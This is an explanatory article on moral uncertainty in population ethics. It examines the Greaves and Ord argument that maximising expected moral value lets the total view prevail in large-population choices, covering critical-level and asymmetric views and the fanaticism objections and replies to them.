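# Moral uncertainty about population ethics and the dominance of the total view

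## Theories of population ethics and the expected-value rule before 2017

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people will exist. Examples include whether to have a child, how much to spend on lowering the risk of human extinction, and which climate policy to adopt if warming would shrink the number of people the planet can support. Judging these choices requires, among other things, a population axiology, which is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in who exists and how many people exist. Philosophers have proposed many such theories but have not agreed on one. This raises the question of how someone should make these choices when they do not know which population axiology is true.

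In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord argued that people who rank outcomes by expected moral value will favor the same outcomes as the total view or a closely related view once enough lives are at stake, even if they think that view is probably false. Their argument combines earlier work on population axiologies with earlier work on acting under moral uncertainty.

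An axiology is the part of a morality that ranks outcomes. It leaves open whether anyone must always bring about the best one. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that the problem is not only for consequentialists, because a person who believes in rights that nobody may violate for the greater good still needs some view about which outcomes are better.

### The main axiologies

Suppose a number measures how well each person's life goes as a whole, with zero marking the threshold at which a life is worth living. Write N for the number of people who ever live in an outcome and W for their average lifetime well-being. The value functions that Greaves and Ord give then come to this:

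| View | Value of an outcome |
|---|---|
| Total | N × W |
| Average | W |
| Variable-value, first version | g(N) × W |
| Variable-value, second version | g(N) × f(W) |
| Critical-level | N × (W − α) |
| Presentism (person-affecting) | total well-being of the people who already exist at the time of the choice |
| Necessitarianism (person-affecting) | total well-being of the people who exist in every available outcome |

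Here g increases with population at a diminishing rate and approaches a ceiling. The function f also increases at a diminishing rate, and α is a fixed level of well-being called the critical level.

The total and average views always agree when the number of people stays the same, but they can disagree about adding people, and each then faces a problem. Derek Parfit described the total view's problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and named it the Repugnant Conclusion. As Parfit worded it, in a passage Ryberg (2019) quotes in *Repugnant Conclusion*, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total well-being of one trillion, while two trillion people at level 1 have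 twice that.

The average view avoids this, but it implies that adding a person whose life is worse than no life can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose 100 people are at level 80. Adding one person at −20 lowers the average to about 79, while adding 100 people at +20 lowers it to 50, so on the average view it is better to add the one person.

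Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka worked out in the 1980s, are a compromise between the total and average views. When the population is small, g(N) grows almost in step with N, and they behave like the total view. When the population is large, g(N) is near its ceiling, so extra people hardly raise it and they behave like the average view. Variable-value views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion because a world of lives at level 1 can never be worth more than the ceiling, however many people live in it. But because they approximate the average view in large populations, they also imply the Sadistic Conclusion there.

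On a critical-level view, adding a person improves an outcome only if their well-being exceeds a critical level, α. The total view is the special case where α is zero. Defenders of critical levels usually set α higher, so that adding many people with barely tolerable lives makes an outcome worse. But if α is 10, adding 100 people at level 5 changes the value of the world by −500, while adding one person at −20 changes it by only −30, so adding the one person is the better option, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. According to Greaves, a low critical level brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, and each increase in the level makes the sadistic cases worse.

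Some failures of this kind are unavoidable, because impossibility theorems show that no axiology can satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions all at once. Every such theorem includes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, or a close variant of it, among its conditions. Some philosophers therefore accept that conclusion, others give up a different condition, and Thomas (2018) argues that the theorems rest on assumptions about equality and the structure of welfare that are open to question. Someone who considers the options fairly and finds a serious drawback in each has good reason to be unsure which to accept.

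### Neutrality and the asymmetry

Many people first react to the total view by denying that we have any moral reason to create a person just because that person's life would be happy. In a often-quoted line from 1973, Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Presentism and necessitarianism try to turn this intuition of neutrality into an axiology. Presentism counts only people who already exist, and necessitarianism counts only those who will exist whatever we choose.

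John Broome showed that adding a person cannot always leave the world exactly as good as before. If it did, adding someone at wellbeing level 5 and adding the same person at level 100 would both leave the world equally good, so the two additions would be equally good. But adding the person at level 100 is plainly better.

Presentism avoids that contradiction by ignoring future people, with results that few could accept. If one policy leads to a future population in bliss and another to an equally large future population in torment, and nobody alive today is affected, the presentist must call the outcomes equally good. Necessitarianism has a stranger defect, which is that adding an option can change how two others compare. If a child will exist under either of two options but will be far happier under one, the necessitarian prefers that one. But if there is also a third option under which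 the child never exists, the child's well-being no longer counts in the comparison between the original two.

A weaker form of neutrality covers only lives worth living. Most people who see no reason to create a happy child see a strong reason not to create one whose life would be nothing but suffering. Philosophers call this difference the procreation asymmetry. On an asymmetric view, adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse, but adding a happy one does not make it better. Neither presentism nor necessitarianism, as Greaves and Ord define them, yields the asymmetry, because both give a miserable extra person as little weight as a happy one.

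### Rules for the morally uncertain

A person's credence in a theory is their degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. Someone might have credence 0.4 in the average view, 0.3 in a person-affecting view, and the rest spread across other theories. Greaves and Ord use the term "effective axiology" for the ranking of outcomes that such a person should use when making decisions. The rival rules for handling moral uncertainty are different ways of finding that ranking.

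One answer is that the effective axiology is the true one, and uncertainty about it changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* counts Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among its defenders. Weatherson thinks that steering by one's moral credences shows a fetish for rightness as such, rather than concern for the people and things that matter. Harman argues that if moral beliefs settled what one ought to do, moral ignorance would be an excuse, and it is not. These arguments are about motive and blame, and they don't help an uncertain person decide what to do. Greaves and Ord call the answer "singularly unhelpful", which seems fair as a complaint about guidance, though defenders could reply that no better guidance exists.

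A more usable rule is to follow the theory in which one has most credence. It matches how people talk when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians, and it never requires comparing one theory's values with another's. But a person may have very little credence even in their favourite theory. If they have credence 0.1 in it and spread the rest thinly over others, the rule can select an option that they are 90 percent sure is much worse than an alternative. The result can also depend on how one counts theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone almost certain that benefits to the worse off matter more, but unsure exactly how much more. If that person's confidence is divided among 98 slightly different theories at 1 percent each, a rival theory at 2 percent becomes the favourite, and the rule follows it in every choice.

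The main objection to the favourite-theory rule is that it ignores how much is at stake. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives a case that can be illustrated with credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another. A risky option is worth 5 on the likelier theory and 1 on the other, while a safe option is worth 4 on both. The rule picks the risky option, which is worth one unit more than the safe one if the likelier theory is true and three units less if it is false.

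Gustafsson, who had earlier defended the rule, did not think this objection was enough by itself, because it assumes that a unit on one theory is comparable with a unit on the other. A version without that assumption changed Gustafsson's mind. In this version, a person splits their credence evenly between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 0.6, but not which one. They will then choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. Following the rule means always taking the risky option. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, and by symmetry 3.4 on the other. Always taking the safe option gives 4 on both. This counts heavily against the rule, because it commits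 a person to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory they take seriously.

The remaining rule treats moral uncertainty like any other. The expected moral value (EMV) of an option is the value each theory gives it, weighted by credence in that theory and summed:

EMV(X) = c₁V₁(X) + c₂V₂(X) + …

where c₁ is one's credence in the first theory and V₁(X) the value of X on that theory, and so on. Applied to choices, the rule goes by the name of maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. In Gustafsson's simple case the risky option scores 3.4 and the safe one 4.

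MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by questioning whether moral uncertainty differs from other uncertainty in a way that calls for a different rule. The fact that moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily does not justify one, because truths about the digits of π also hold necessarily, and someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7. The subject matter does not seem to justify one either. Suppose a diner is sure that eating a person would be wrong but unsure whether a chicken is a person in the relevant sense, and cannot tell whether the doubt concerns what chickens experience or which experiences matter morally. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, the diner might have to find out which kind it was before deciding whether to order chicken.

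This is a good argument for treating moral uncertainty like ordinary risk, but it doesn't show that expected value is the right rule for either. Any flaw in expected value as a response to ordinary risk will also be a flaw in EMV, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that if a more cautious rule proves right for ordinary risk, it should replace theirs. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, object that the dominant rules demand too much and leave no room for acts beyond the call of duty. MacAskill and colleagues answer the first objection by saying that demandingness already lowers the credence we should give to demanding theories, and should not be counted again as an objection to the rule.

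### Stakes and the common scale

Under EMV a theory's influence depends on credence and on stakes together, and stakes can win by a wide margin. The extreme case, which Greaves and Ord trace to Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, and to MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, involves a theory on which all options are equally good. Give it credence 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 equally between two ordinary theories. When one compares any two options, the first theory contributes 0.999 times a difference of zero. The ranking is exactly what it would have been with credence one half in each of the ordinary theories and none in the other. (MacAskill's paper disputes a stronger claim of Ross's, that a rational person may simply assume nihilism to be false.)

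Greaves and Ord say that a theory overpowers its rivals when it determines the EMV ranking despite low credence, because the stakes on it are so high. The stakes on the rival theories need not be zero, only small enough by comparison. Similarly, locking a bicycle can be worthwhile even if theft is unlikely, because turning a key takes little effort compared with losing the bicycle.

But small compared with what? Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with two populations. A has 4 people at well-being 50, for a total of 200. B has 16 people at well-being 25, for a total of 400. The average view favours A and the total view B. For someone with credence one half in each, the obvious sum is

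EMV(B) − EMV(A) = ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = −12.5 + 100 = 87.5,

and B wins. Now multiply the average view's numbers by a million, so that A is worth 50 million on that view and B 25 million. As an axiology nothing about it has changed: it puts outcomes in the same order, and the ratios between differences in value are the same. Yet the first term of the sum is now −12.5 million, and A wins. It does not take a million, either. Any factor above eight reverses the result.

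EMV therefore needs intertheoretic comparisons, which are judgements of how large a value difference on one theory is compared with a value difference on another. Gustafsson likens them to exchange rates between currencies and doubts that there is a natural rate between the total and average views. Equating a unit of average well-being with a unit of total well-being would give the average view almost no influence on most choices, and any other rate looks arbitrary. Some philosophers, including Hedden, conclude that no such comparisons exist, in which case EMV cannot be applied.

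For some pairs of theories, however, there is a plausible rate. Content-based comparison looks for cases in which two theories agree about what is valuable and sets their units equal there. The total view and presentism, for example, both value improving the life of someone who already exists, and they seem to disagree only about who else counts. The method therefore assigns one unit of well-being for an existing person the same value on both. Giving that unit to each of ten future people is then worth ten times as much on the total view and nothing on presentism. The method does not work when theories have too little in common, as with utilitarian and Kantian ethics. Philosophers have proposed substitutes, such as variance normalisation, which equalises the spread of values across theories.

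Even the total and average views agree when population size is fixed. Adding one unit to one person's well-being raises the total by 1 and the average by 1/N, so the two views can be matched by multiplying the average view's values by N. In the example, N could be 4 or 16. B wins by 50 if the views are matched at the size of A, but A wins by 100 if they are matched at the size of B. The 2017 argument requires only that some conversion rate between the views exists and stays fixed as the population grows.

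## The 2017 argument: why the total view prevails as populations grow

Greaves and Ord apply the expected-value rule to three choices: whether to add one person to the world, whether to accept a higher risk of human extinction for a present benefit, and whether to settle other planets. In each case they fix a person's credences and the exchange rates between theories, let one population grow, and work out how much is at stake on each theory. Any credence above zero in the total view is enough for it to prevail eventually, and further growth never reverses the ranking. They do not claim that the total view prevails in every choice, and they acknowledge cases in which far more is at stake on some other view.

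### Adding one person

The first choice is whether to add one person whose life would be worth living but worse than average. The existing population grows, while its average well-being and the new person's well-being stay the same.

Suppose that N people have an average well-being of 50 and that the new person would be at 10. On the total view, adding this person improves the world by 10, whatever N is. On the average view it makes the world worse, by an amount that depends on N:

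(50N + 10)/(N + 1) − 50 = −40/(N + 1)

In a world of 9 people the average drops by 4, and in a world of 3,999 it drops by 0.01. Now take someone with credence 0.01 in the total view and 0.99 in the average view, who treats a unit on one as worth a unit on the other. For this person, adding has the higher EMV when

0.01 × 10 > 0.99 × 40/(N + 1),

which is true once N exceeds 395. So in a world of 400 people, someone who is 99 percent sure that the addition makes things worse should still rank it as an improvement.

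A lower credence in the total view only raises the threshold. At a credence of one in a million, the threshold is about four million people. Rescaling has the same effect. If a unit on the average view counts for a million times as much, the threshold at 1 percent credence rises to about 396 million. But the exchange rate between the views has to stay fixed. Matching the two views by multiplying the average view's values by N would keep the loss on the average view close to 40 in any large world, so the total view would never prevail at 1 percent credence.

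The other rivals on Greaves and Ord's list also fail to offset the total view's constant 10 when the population is large. On variable-value views, the loss shrinks towards zero because the average hardly moves and the weight given to population size is already near its ceiling. On presentism and necessitarianism, the addition makes no difference however large the population is, since the new person does not count.

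The result conflicts with the intuition that led Hurka to variable-value views, that adding people with below-average welfare improves a small world but makes a crowded one worse. For someone who splits their credence between the total and average views and follows EMV, the addition is more likely to count as a loss in the small world than in the crowded one.

### Extinction risk and space settlement

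In the second choice, a risky action would slightly raise the well-being of everyone alive now but would carry a probability p that no later generation ever exists. The safe option forgoes the benefit. This time the future population grows. If it would contain D people with average well-being w, then on the total view the safe option is better by

p × D × w − (benefit to present people).

The benefit is a fixed amount, while the first term grows with D without limit.

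On the person-affecting views, the risky option is better by exactly the benefit to present people, however large D is. Even the necessitarian does not count future people, because in one of the possible outcomes they never exist. On the average view, the difference between the options is also bounded, because an outcome's average can never exceed the well-being of its best-off member. Since Greaves and Ord assume that future people would be better off than present ones, a defender of the average view may well favour safety too. In the first choice the stakes on rival views shrank to nothing, whereas here they stay bounded while the stakes on the total view grow.

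Space settlement works the same way. People alive at the time would make some sacrifice to found n settlements, whose inhabitants would have lives worth living but perhaps much worse than lives on Earth. On the total view, each settlement adds the same positive amount, so the gain grows with n. On a person-affecting view, only the sacrifice counts, and it is the same however large n is. If average welfare is 50 on Earth and 10 in the settlements, no number of settlements can lower the overall average by more than 40.

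Because the gap in EMV grows without limit, the argument also applies to actions that are unlikely to work. An action that raises the chance of settlement only slightly still has the higher EMV if enough people could eventually live in the settlements.

However, a bounded view may not come near its bound until the population is very large. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that when a choice leaves a very large background population unaffected, the average view ranks the options almost as an additive view would, with each extra life adding or subtracting a roughly constant amount. The paper argues that real background populations are large enough to make avoiding an existential catastrophe considerably more important on the average view. By the same reasoning, if future lives would fall below the background average, the loss on the average view grows almost in proportion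 to their number until that number is comparable with the background population. If one unit of value on the average view is set equal to one unit on the total view, this hardly matters, because each life changes the average by a minute amount. If the exchange rate gives the average view more weight, the loss could matter across the whole range of futures that anyone thinks likely.

### Estimates for real populations

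To find out whether real populations are large enough, Greaves and Ord consider someone who splits their credence between the total view and a person-affecting view. They use content-based comparison to put the two views on one scale.

For extinction they assume that humanity will last another million years on average, with seven billion people in each century, each living for a hundred years. That makes 10,000 × 7 billion, or 7 × 10¹³, future lives. Present people give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being, and the sacrifice lowers the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If future lives are as good as present ones, the sums are:

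- cost: 0.001 × 7 billion = 7 million lives' worth of well-being
- expected gain: 7 × 10¹³ / 100,000 = 700 million lives' worth

The sacrifice is a loss of 7 million on the person-affecting view but a net gain of 693 million, 99 times as large, on the total view. The total view therefore determines the ranking if the person's credence in it is above about 1 percent.

The estimate for settlement is far more lopsided. Greaves and Ord imagine settling one in a million of the planets in the galaxy, or about 100,000. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, and present people give up 10 percent of their quality of life for a hundred years. The gain is then 100,000 × 2,000 × 700 million × ½, or 7 × 10¹⁶ lives' worth of well-being at the present level, against a loss of 700 million. The ratio is 100 million, so a credence of about 1 in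 100 million in the total view is enough for it to prevail.

Greaves and Ord say that the total view would still prevail for any remotely reasonable credences if there were only ten settlements, each lasting a thousand years. On those figures the ratio falls to 49 and the threshold rises to 2 percent, which is low but no longer negligible. The large ratio also depends on the sacrifice being certain to produce the settlements. If the sacrifice gave only a one-in-a-million chance of producing them, the ratio would be 99 again.

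The extinction estimate is the more fragile of the two, and it depends heavily on the figure of a million years. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. For example, if humanity faced a constant 1 percent risk of extinction per century, it could expect to last only about another 100 centuries. On Greaves and Ord's figures, the expected gain would then be worth 7 million lives, the same as the cost, so the total view would give no reason to make the sacrifice.

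Greaves and Ord call a million years a very conservative estimate because it is an average over all possible lifespans. A one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a billion years is enough to bring that average to a million. Ord argues in a later book, discussed in Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), that the present period of high risk is unlikely to last more than a few centuries. The million-year estimate is therefore defensible, but anyone who combines it with a high estimate of present risk needs a reason to expect that risk to fall.

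All of these figures also depend on content-based comparison. Under structural comparison, which matches theories by the spread of their values, the total view overpowers other theories much less easily.

### Critical levels

So far the total view has been the only theory on which every extra life adds a constant amount. Critical-level views share that feature, and Greaves and Ord show that under EMV they combine with the total view into a single theory. Take someone with credence 0.4 in the total view and 0.1 in a view with critical level α. For a population of N people with average well-being W, the two together contribute

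0.4 × N × W + 0.1 × N × (W − α) = 0.5 × N × (W − α/5).

This is what credence 0.5 in a single view with critical level α/5 would contribute. Strictly speaking, then, the view that prevails in a large population is a critical-level view whose level is the credence-weighted average of all the levels the person takes seriously.

If α is 20, the averaged level here is 4. A future of lives at 10 still counts as a gain, so the earlier verdicts stand. But a future of lives at 3 counts as a loss of one unit per life, and that loss grows without limit as the population does. The argument for the total view would then work against it, because the averaged view would outweigh everything that favoured survival or expansion. A shift in credence can cause the same reversal. With credence of 0.1 in the total view and 0.4 in the critical-level view, the averaged level is 16, and even a future of lives at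 10 counts as a loss.

Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to suppose that future people would have welfare above the averaged critical level. Mogensen is less sure. A critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is probably above the welfare of nearly all non-human animals, even if their lives are worth living. It is probably also above the welfare of the very short-lived copies of emulated human minds that some writers expect in a future economy. Uncertainty also pushes the averaged level only upward, since no plausible additive view has a critical level below zero.

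If most of the background population consists of wild animals whose lives are on balance bad, the average view behaves like a critical-level view with a negative level, and credence in it could offset some of the credence in positive levels. Mogensen treats this as an open possibility. Whether the two cancel out depends on the exchange rate.

### Theories outside the argument

The argument covers only theories that Greaves and Ord describe as mathematically well behaved. Such a theory must rank outcomes and measure how much better one is than another. Its ranking must be complete, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared, and must contain no cycles. The value of an outcome must not depend on which outcome is actual. Greaves and Ord say that they could drop this last condition without changing their result, but they call the restriction to complete and acyclic rankings "a moderately large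 restriction in practice".

It is large because it excludes many of the better versions of neutrality about creating happy people. If adding a happy person can't always leave the world exactly as good as before, a natural fallback is that the two outcomes are not comparable. *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2020) explores one such view, asymmetric comparativism, on which a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, while a good life is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as never existing. EMV can't include a view with such gaps in its sum, because the view doesn't assign numbers to the outcomes it treats as incomparable.

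Cycles arise just as naturally. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) shows this with a rule of minimising harm. Under this rule, a person's harm is the most by which they could have been better off under another available option, with nonexistence counted as zero.

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
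| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

In pairwise comparisons, the rule selects option 2 over option 1, because Adam is worse off by 5 under option 1. It selects option 3 over option 2, because Eve and Cain gain more than Adam loses. But it selects option 1 over option 3, because Adam is worse off by 5 under option 3 and nobody has a complaint about not existing. Thomas thinks the asymmetry itself strongly suggests this pattern, whatever rule one builds on it.

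Greaves and Ord do not claim that their argument covers every well-behaved theory. They point out that a "Reverse Total View", which values each outcome at minus its total well-being, would not be overpowered, though nobody would accept it. They explain that a plausible theory would avoid being overpowered in the extinction and settlement cases only if its opposition to the option favoured by the total view grew without bound as the population grew. They doubt that any serious candidate does this, apart from critical-level views.

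That doubt seems hasty. Some egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, and Mogensen considers measuring its badness by adding up the differences in well-being between every pair of people. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the population. If half of a population is at 10 and half at 20, then with two people the total well-being is 30 and the inequality is 10. With 2,000 people the total is 30,000 and the inequality is ten million. Given any fixed weight, however small, this measure overpowers the total view itself in a large enough population. Greaves and Ord say their results also hold for versions of their theories that give priority to the worse off, but they get those versions by changing the type of average, and a sum over pairs is not an average. An averaged index of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, avoids the problem. But for someone unsure which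 measure is right, the 2017 argument applies again, and the sum overpowers the average.

### Asymmetric views

A more familiar rival, the asymmetric view, is also missing from Greaves and Ord's list. The simplest version adds up the well-being of the miserable and counts happy lives as zero. If a fixed share of future people will be miserable, then on this view the badness of the future grows in proportion to the number of people in it, which is what the test requires.

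An illustration with invented numbers, which are not Greaves and Ord's, shows what follows. Suppose that the future will contain D people, of whom 1 percent are miserable, at −m, and the rest are at 1. On the total view the future is worth D × (0.99 − 0.01m), and on the asymmetric view it is worth −D × 0.01m. With credence c in the total view and a in the asymmetric view, and the same unit on both, having the future is better than not having it when

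c × (0.99 − 0.01m) > a × 0.01m.

D no longer appears, so a larger future no longer helps the total view. The result now depends on how confident the person is in each view and how bad the worst lives are. If m is 1, survival has the higher EMV as long as c is more than 1/98 of a, so the total view can still prevail with little credence. If m is 50, c has to be slightly larger than a. If m is above 99, the future is bad on the total view as well.

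Some philosophers would put even more weight on the miserable. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) presents an argument from intuitively plausible principles that there is some depth of suffering that no amount of well-being can compensate for. Someone who accepted this would think a future containing such suffering was bad, however many happy lives it also contained.

How much of this threatens the 2017 argument depends on whether a believer in the asymmetry has to add values up in this way. Holtug assumed so when he argued that the asymmetry favours extinction, on the grounds that any future will include some miserable people and that the happiness of the others counts for nothing. In the 2023 paper Mogensen replies that this treats a bad thing plus a neutral thing as always bad, which believers in the asymmetry have independent reason to deny. Compare three outcomes:

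- one person at 5
- the same person at 5, with two others at 1 and 1
- the same person at 5, with the two others at −1 and 5

The third outcome seems better than the second, since one person's gain of 4 outweighs another's loss of 2. If adding happy people never makes an outcome worse, the second is not worse than the first. The third is therefore not worse than the first either, even though it contains a miserable life. Happy lives can apparently neutralise bad ones, a feature Broome calls greediness. By similar reasoning, they can also neutralise good things, so someone who accepts the asymmetry may be unable to say that extinction would be worse than survival, even if all future lives would be good. This view does not oppose survival as the simple sum does, but it leaves survival and extinction incomparable in many cases, so it is among the theories that Greaves and Ord set aside.

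Thomas reaches a similar position with a theory about choice. He proposes that creating good lives can offset creating bad ones, so it is permissible, but never required, to create a mixed group whose members are well off on average. On "hard" versions, good lives cannot justify any cost to people who exist anyway, and on "soft" versions they can. If the future is good on average, the case against it on any of Thomas's four main versions is at most the cost to existing people, which does not grow with the number of future lives. The opposition in the numerical example is therefore unlimited because happy lives are not allowed to offset miserable ones, and not because of the asymmetry alone. Someone with most of their credence in Thomas's kind of view has less reason to expect the total view to face an opposing view with equally large stakes, though EMV would need extending before it could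 include theories that rank options in cycles.

Thomas also considers a future that will probably be great but has small and equal chances of extinction and of being "drab", with lives that are on average barely worth living. One can do nothing, pay to remove the risk of extinction, or pay the same amount to replace the drab future with a great one. Thomas assumes that the drab future would contain enough bad lives for their expected badness to exceed the cost to present people. When all three options are available, all four views rule out doing nothing. The two soft views permit either payment, and the two hard views require paying to improve the drab future. None requires removing the risk of extinction, and Thomas doubts that any adjustment to the case would change that. One variant of a hard view, which he tentatively rejects, would require doing nothing. In a talk on the same work, Thomas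 concluded that a great many views would support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

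## Fanaticism: the main objection and the replies to it

Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of enormous value decide a choice. EMV seems to lead to fanaticism, because the 2017 argument works for any credence in the total view above zero. Greaves and Ord raise this worry themselves and expect some readers to see their result as a reason to reject EMV.

### The Effective Repugnant Conclusion

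People who reject the total view because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion may find that EMV leads them to a similar conclusion. The Effective Repugnant Conclusion is that for any outcome A, however many people it contains and however happy they are, a person's effective axiology ranks some outcome Z above A, even though nobody's life in Z is more than barely worth living.

For example, someone might have credence 0.01 in the total view and 0.99 in the average view. Population A contains ten billion people at level 100, and population Z contains N people at level 1. If we match the two views at the size of A, one unit of average well-being counts as much as ten billion units of total well-being, which gives the average view plenty of weight. Replacing A with Z is then a loss of 990 billion on the average view and a gain of N minus one trillion on the total view. Z has the higher EMV once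 N exceeds about 99 trillion. If the credence in the total view is only one in a million, N has to be about 990 quadrillion, but some N is large enough for any credence above zero.

EMV does not always imply this conclusion, because a person's averaged critical level may be above zero, in which case a huge population below that level counts as a huge loss. EMV does imply the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion, on which some population whose members are all barely above the averaged level ranks above A. If most of a person's credence in critical-level views is in the total view, the averaged level is close to zero and the weak version is hardly any weaker. A high averaged level makes Z look better, but it brings back the sadistic cases that are a problem for critical-level views.

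Greaves and Ord offer a partial defence. On most rival views, the difference in value between A and Z is modest, while on the total view it grows without limit as Z gets larger. Someone could therefore think Z is probably worse than A and still have a reason to rank it higher. Greaves and Ord doubt this will satisfy people who find the original conclusion repugnant. As before, a different fixed exchange rate would only change how large Z has to be to rank above A.

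### Insurance and Pascal's Mugging

In Pascal's Mugging, a case that Greaves and Ord adapt from Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises to use secret powers to repay the victim with any finite amount of utility the victim names. The victim is almost certain that the mugger is lying. But if the victim's credence in the promise is above zero, some reward is large enough that handing over the wallet has higher expected utility than keeping it. Handing it over still seems to be the wrong choice. There are similar moral cases. Someone who is more than 99.9999 percent sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad should not do it because of a tiny credence that it is enormously good.

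On the other hand, insuring a house is sensible even if the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1 percent. Expected utility theory explains why, so Greaves and Ord think that any change made to the theory in response to Pascal's mugging should affect only extreme cases.

Greaves and Ord think their three realistic choices (adding a person, risking extinction and settling space) are more like buying insurance than like Pascal's mugging. They argue that an honest inquirer should probably have a credence of at least 1 percent in the total view or its critical-level relatives, however repugnant the Repugnant Conclusion seems. The recommendations are also fairly mild, since most people already think extinction would be very bad. The Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion is closer to the mugging, because it follows from any credence above zero and many people find it repugnant. Greaves and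 Ord accept that it counts against EMV in its fully general form, but they think EMV needs only a limited change, which would probably not affect its recommendations in the realistic choices.

However, they don't supply the repair. They also say that rejecting EMV outright because of the realistic choices "does not seem unreasonable", and they don't argue against it. Anyone who rejects EMV has to explain why moral uncertainty should work differently from empirical uncertainty. Ruling out theories with infinite stakes would not be enough, because the 2017 argument uses only finite values.

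### Borrowing a cure from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug has credence 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he follows the rule of maximizing expected value, he should not lie. But he should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, which makes the problem worse because the rule then cannot recommend either option. Setting his credence in absolutism to zero would be overconfident, since he might change his mind if all his intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection.

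Their main reply is that ordinary decision theory has the same problem. For example, nobody should completely rule out an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. They think the best way of handling such possibilities will probably also be the best way of handling fanatical moral theories. They also suggest that absolutism may only rank acts, without measuring how much worse one is than another. This might help Doug, but it does not help with the total view, which measures such differences.

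Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the cures carry over so easily. Baker's basic case has two options:

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | High-stakes theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

The second option wins, although the person is almost certain that it is worse.

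A familiar way to avoid fanaticism is to put a limit on value. This can be done by leaving the moral theories as they are and passing their values through a bounded utility function, which represents aversion to risk. Requiring every theory to have a limit will not work, because the total view has none and an uncertain person cannot dismiss it for that reason alone. For the utility function, Baker uses U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which barely changes small values but levels off at 100. The million becomes 100, and the first option has the higher expected utility, 9.97 compared with 5.

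But the same function can remove real differences in stakes. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with credence 0.49 and nothing on its rival, while another is worth 10,000 on the rival, with credence 0.51, and nothing on the first theory. The first option has the higher expected value, 49,000 to 5,100. The function turns both 100,000 and 10,000 into 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49. A higher limit would correct this case, but the problem would return with larger numbers. MacAskill and colleagues add that bounded theories make choices depend oddly on facts about the past.

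Under the 2017 estimates, the credence needed for the total view to prevail depends heavily on the limit. If a function of Baker's kind has a limit of ten billion lives' worth of well-being, and the option of making no sacrifice is set at zero in each choice, the required credence in the extinction case stays at about 1 percent, because the total view's net gain of 693 million lives is far below the limit. In the settlement case, the gain shrinks from 7 × 10¹⁶ to ten billion, and the required credence rises from 1 in 100 million to about 6.5 percent. With a limit of 100 million, the required credence in the extinction case also rises to about 6.5 percent. A local repair is therefore possible, but someone has to justify the choice of limit.

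Baker further objects that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to be averse to risk in moral matters. If they weigh the plain rule against the bounded one, the stakes under the plain rule grow with the claims of the high-stakes theory, while the stakes under the bounded rule hardly change. Fanaticism then threatens to return in the choice between rules. A defender could reply that people should follow the true decision theory, whether or not they know which it is, but this is very close to the advice to follow the true axiology, which Greaves and Ord found unhelpful.

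Another way to avoid fanaticism is to let people ignore possibilities that they know to be false, even if their credence in them is slightly above zero. This seems to deal with the mugger, who is plainly lying. But Baker argues that nobody knows every high-stakes moral theory to be false. Absolutism and the total view have both had serious defenders. There are also amplified theories, which copy the ranking and explanations of an ordinary theory but multiply everything at stake by some number k. Almost any argument for or against the original applies equally to the copy. People also can't pick a value of k and claim to know that every theory above it is false, because they could easily have made the same judgement about a theory just below it.

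Amplified theories can also work against the total view. Suppose someone has credence 0.01 in the total view and 0.00001 in a person-affecting view with its stakes multiplied by a million. In the extinction case, the total view contributes 0.01 × 693 million, or about 7 million, in favour of safety. The amplified view contributes 0.00001 × 7 million × 1 million, or 70 million, against it. A larger future would reverse the result, and so would a little credence in an amplified total view. If theories like these count, what EMV recommends depends on how much credence the person gives each amplification, as well as on the 2017 estimates.

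### Bargaining between theories

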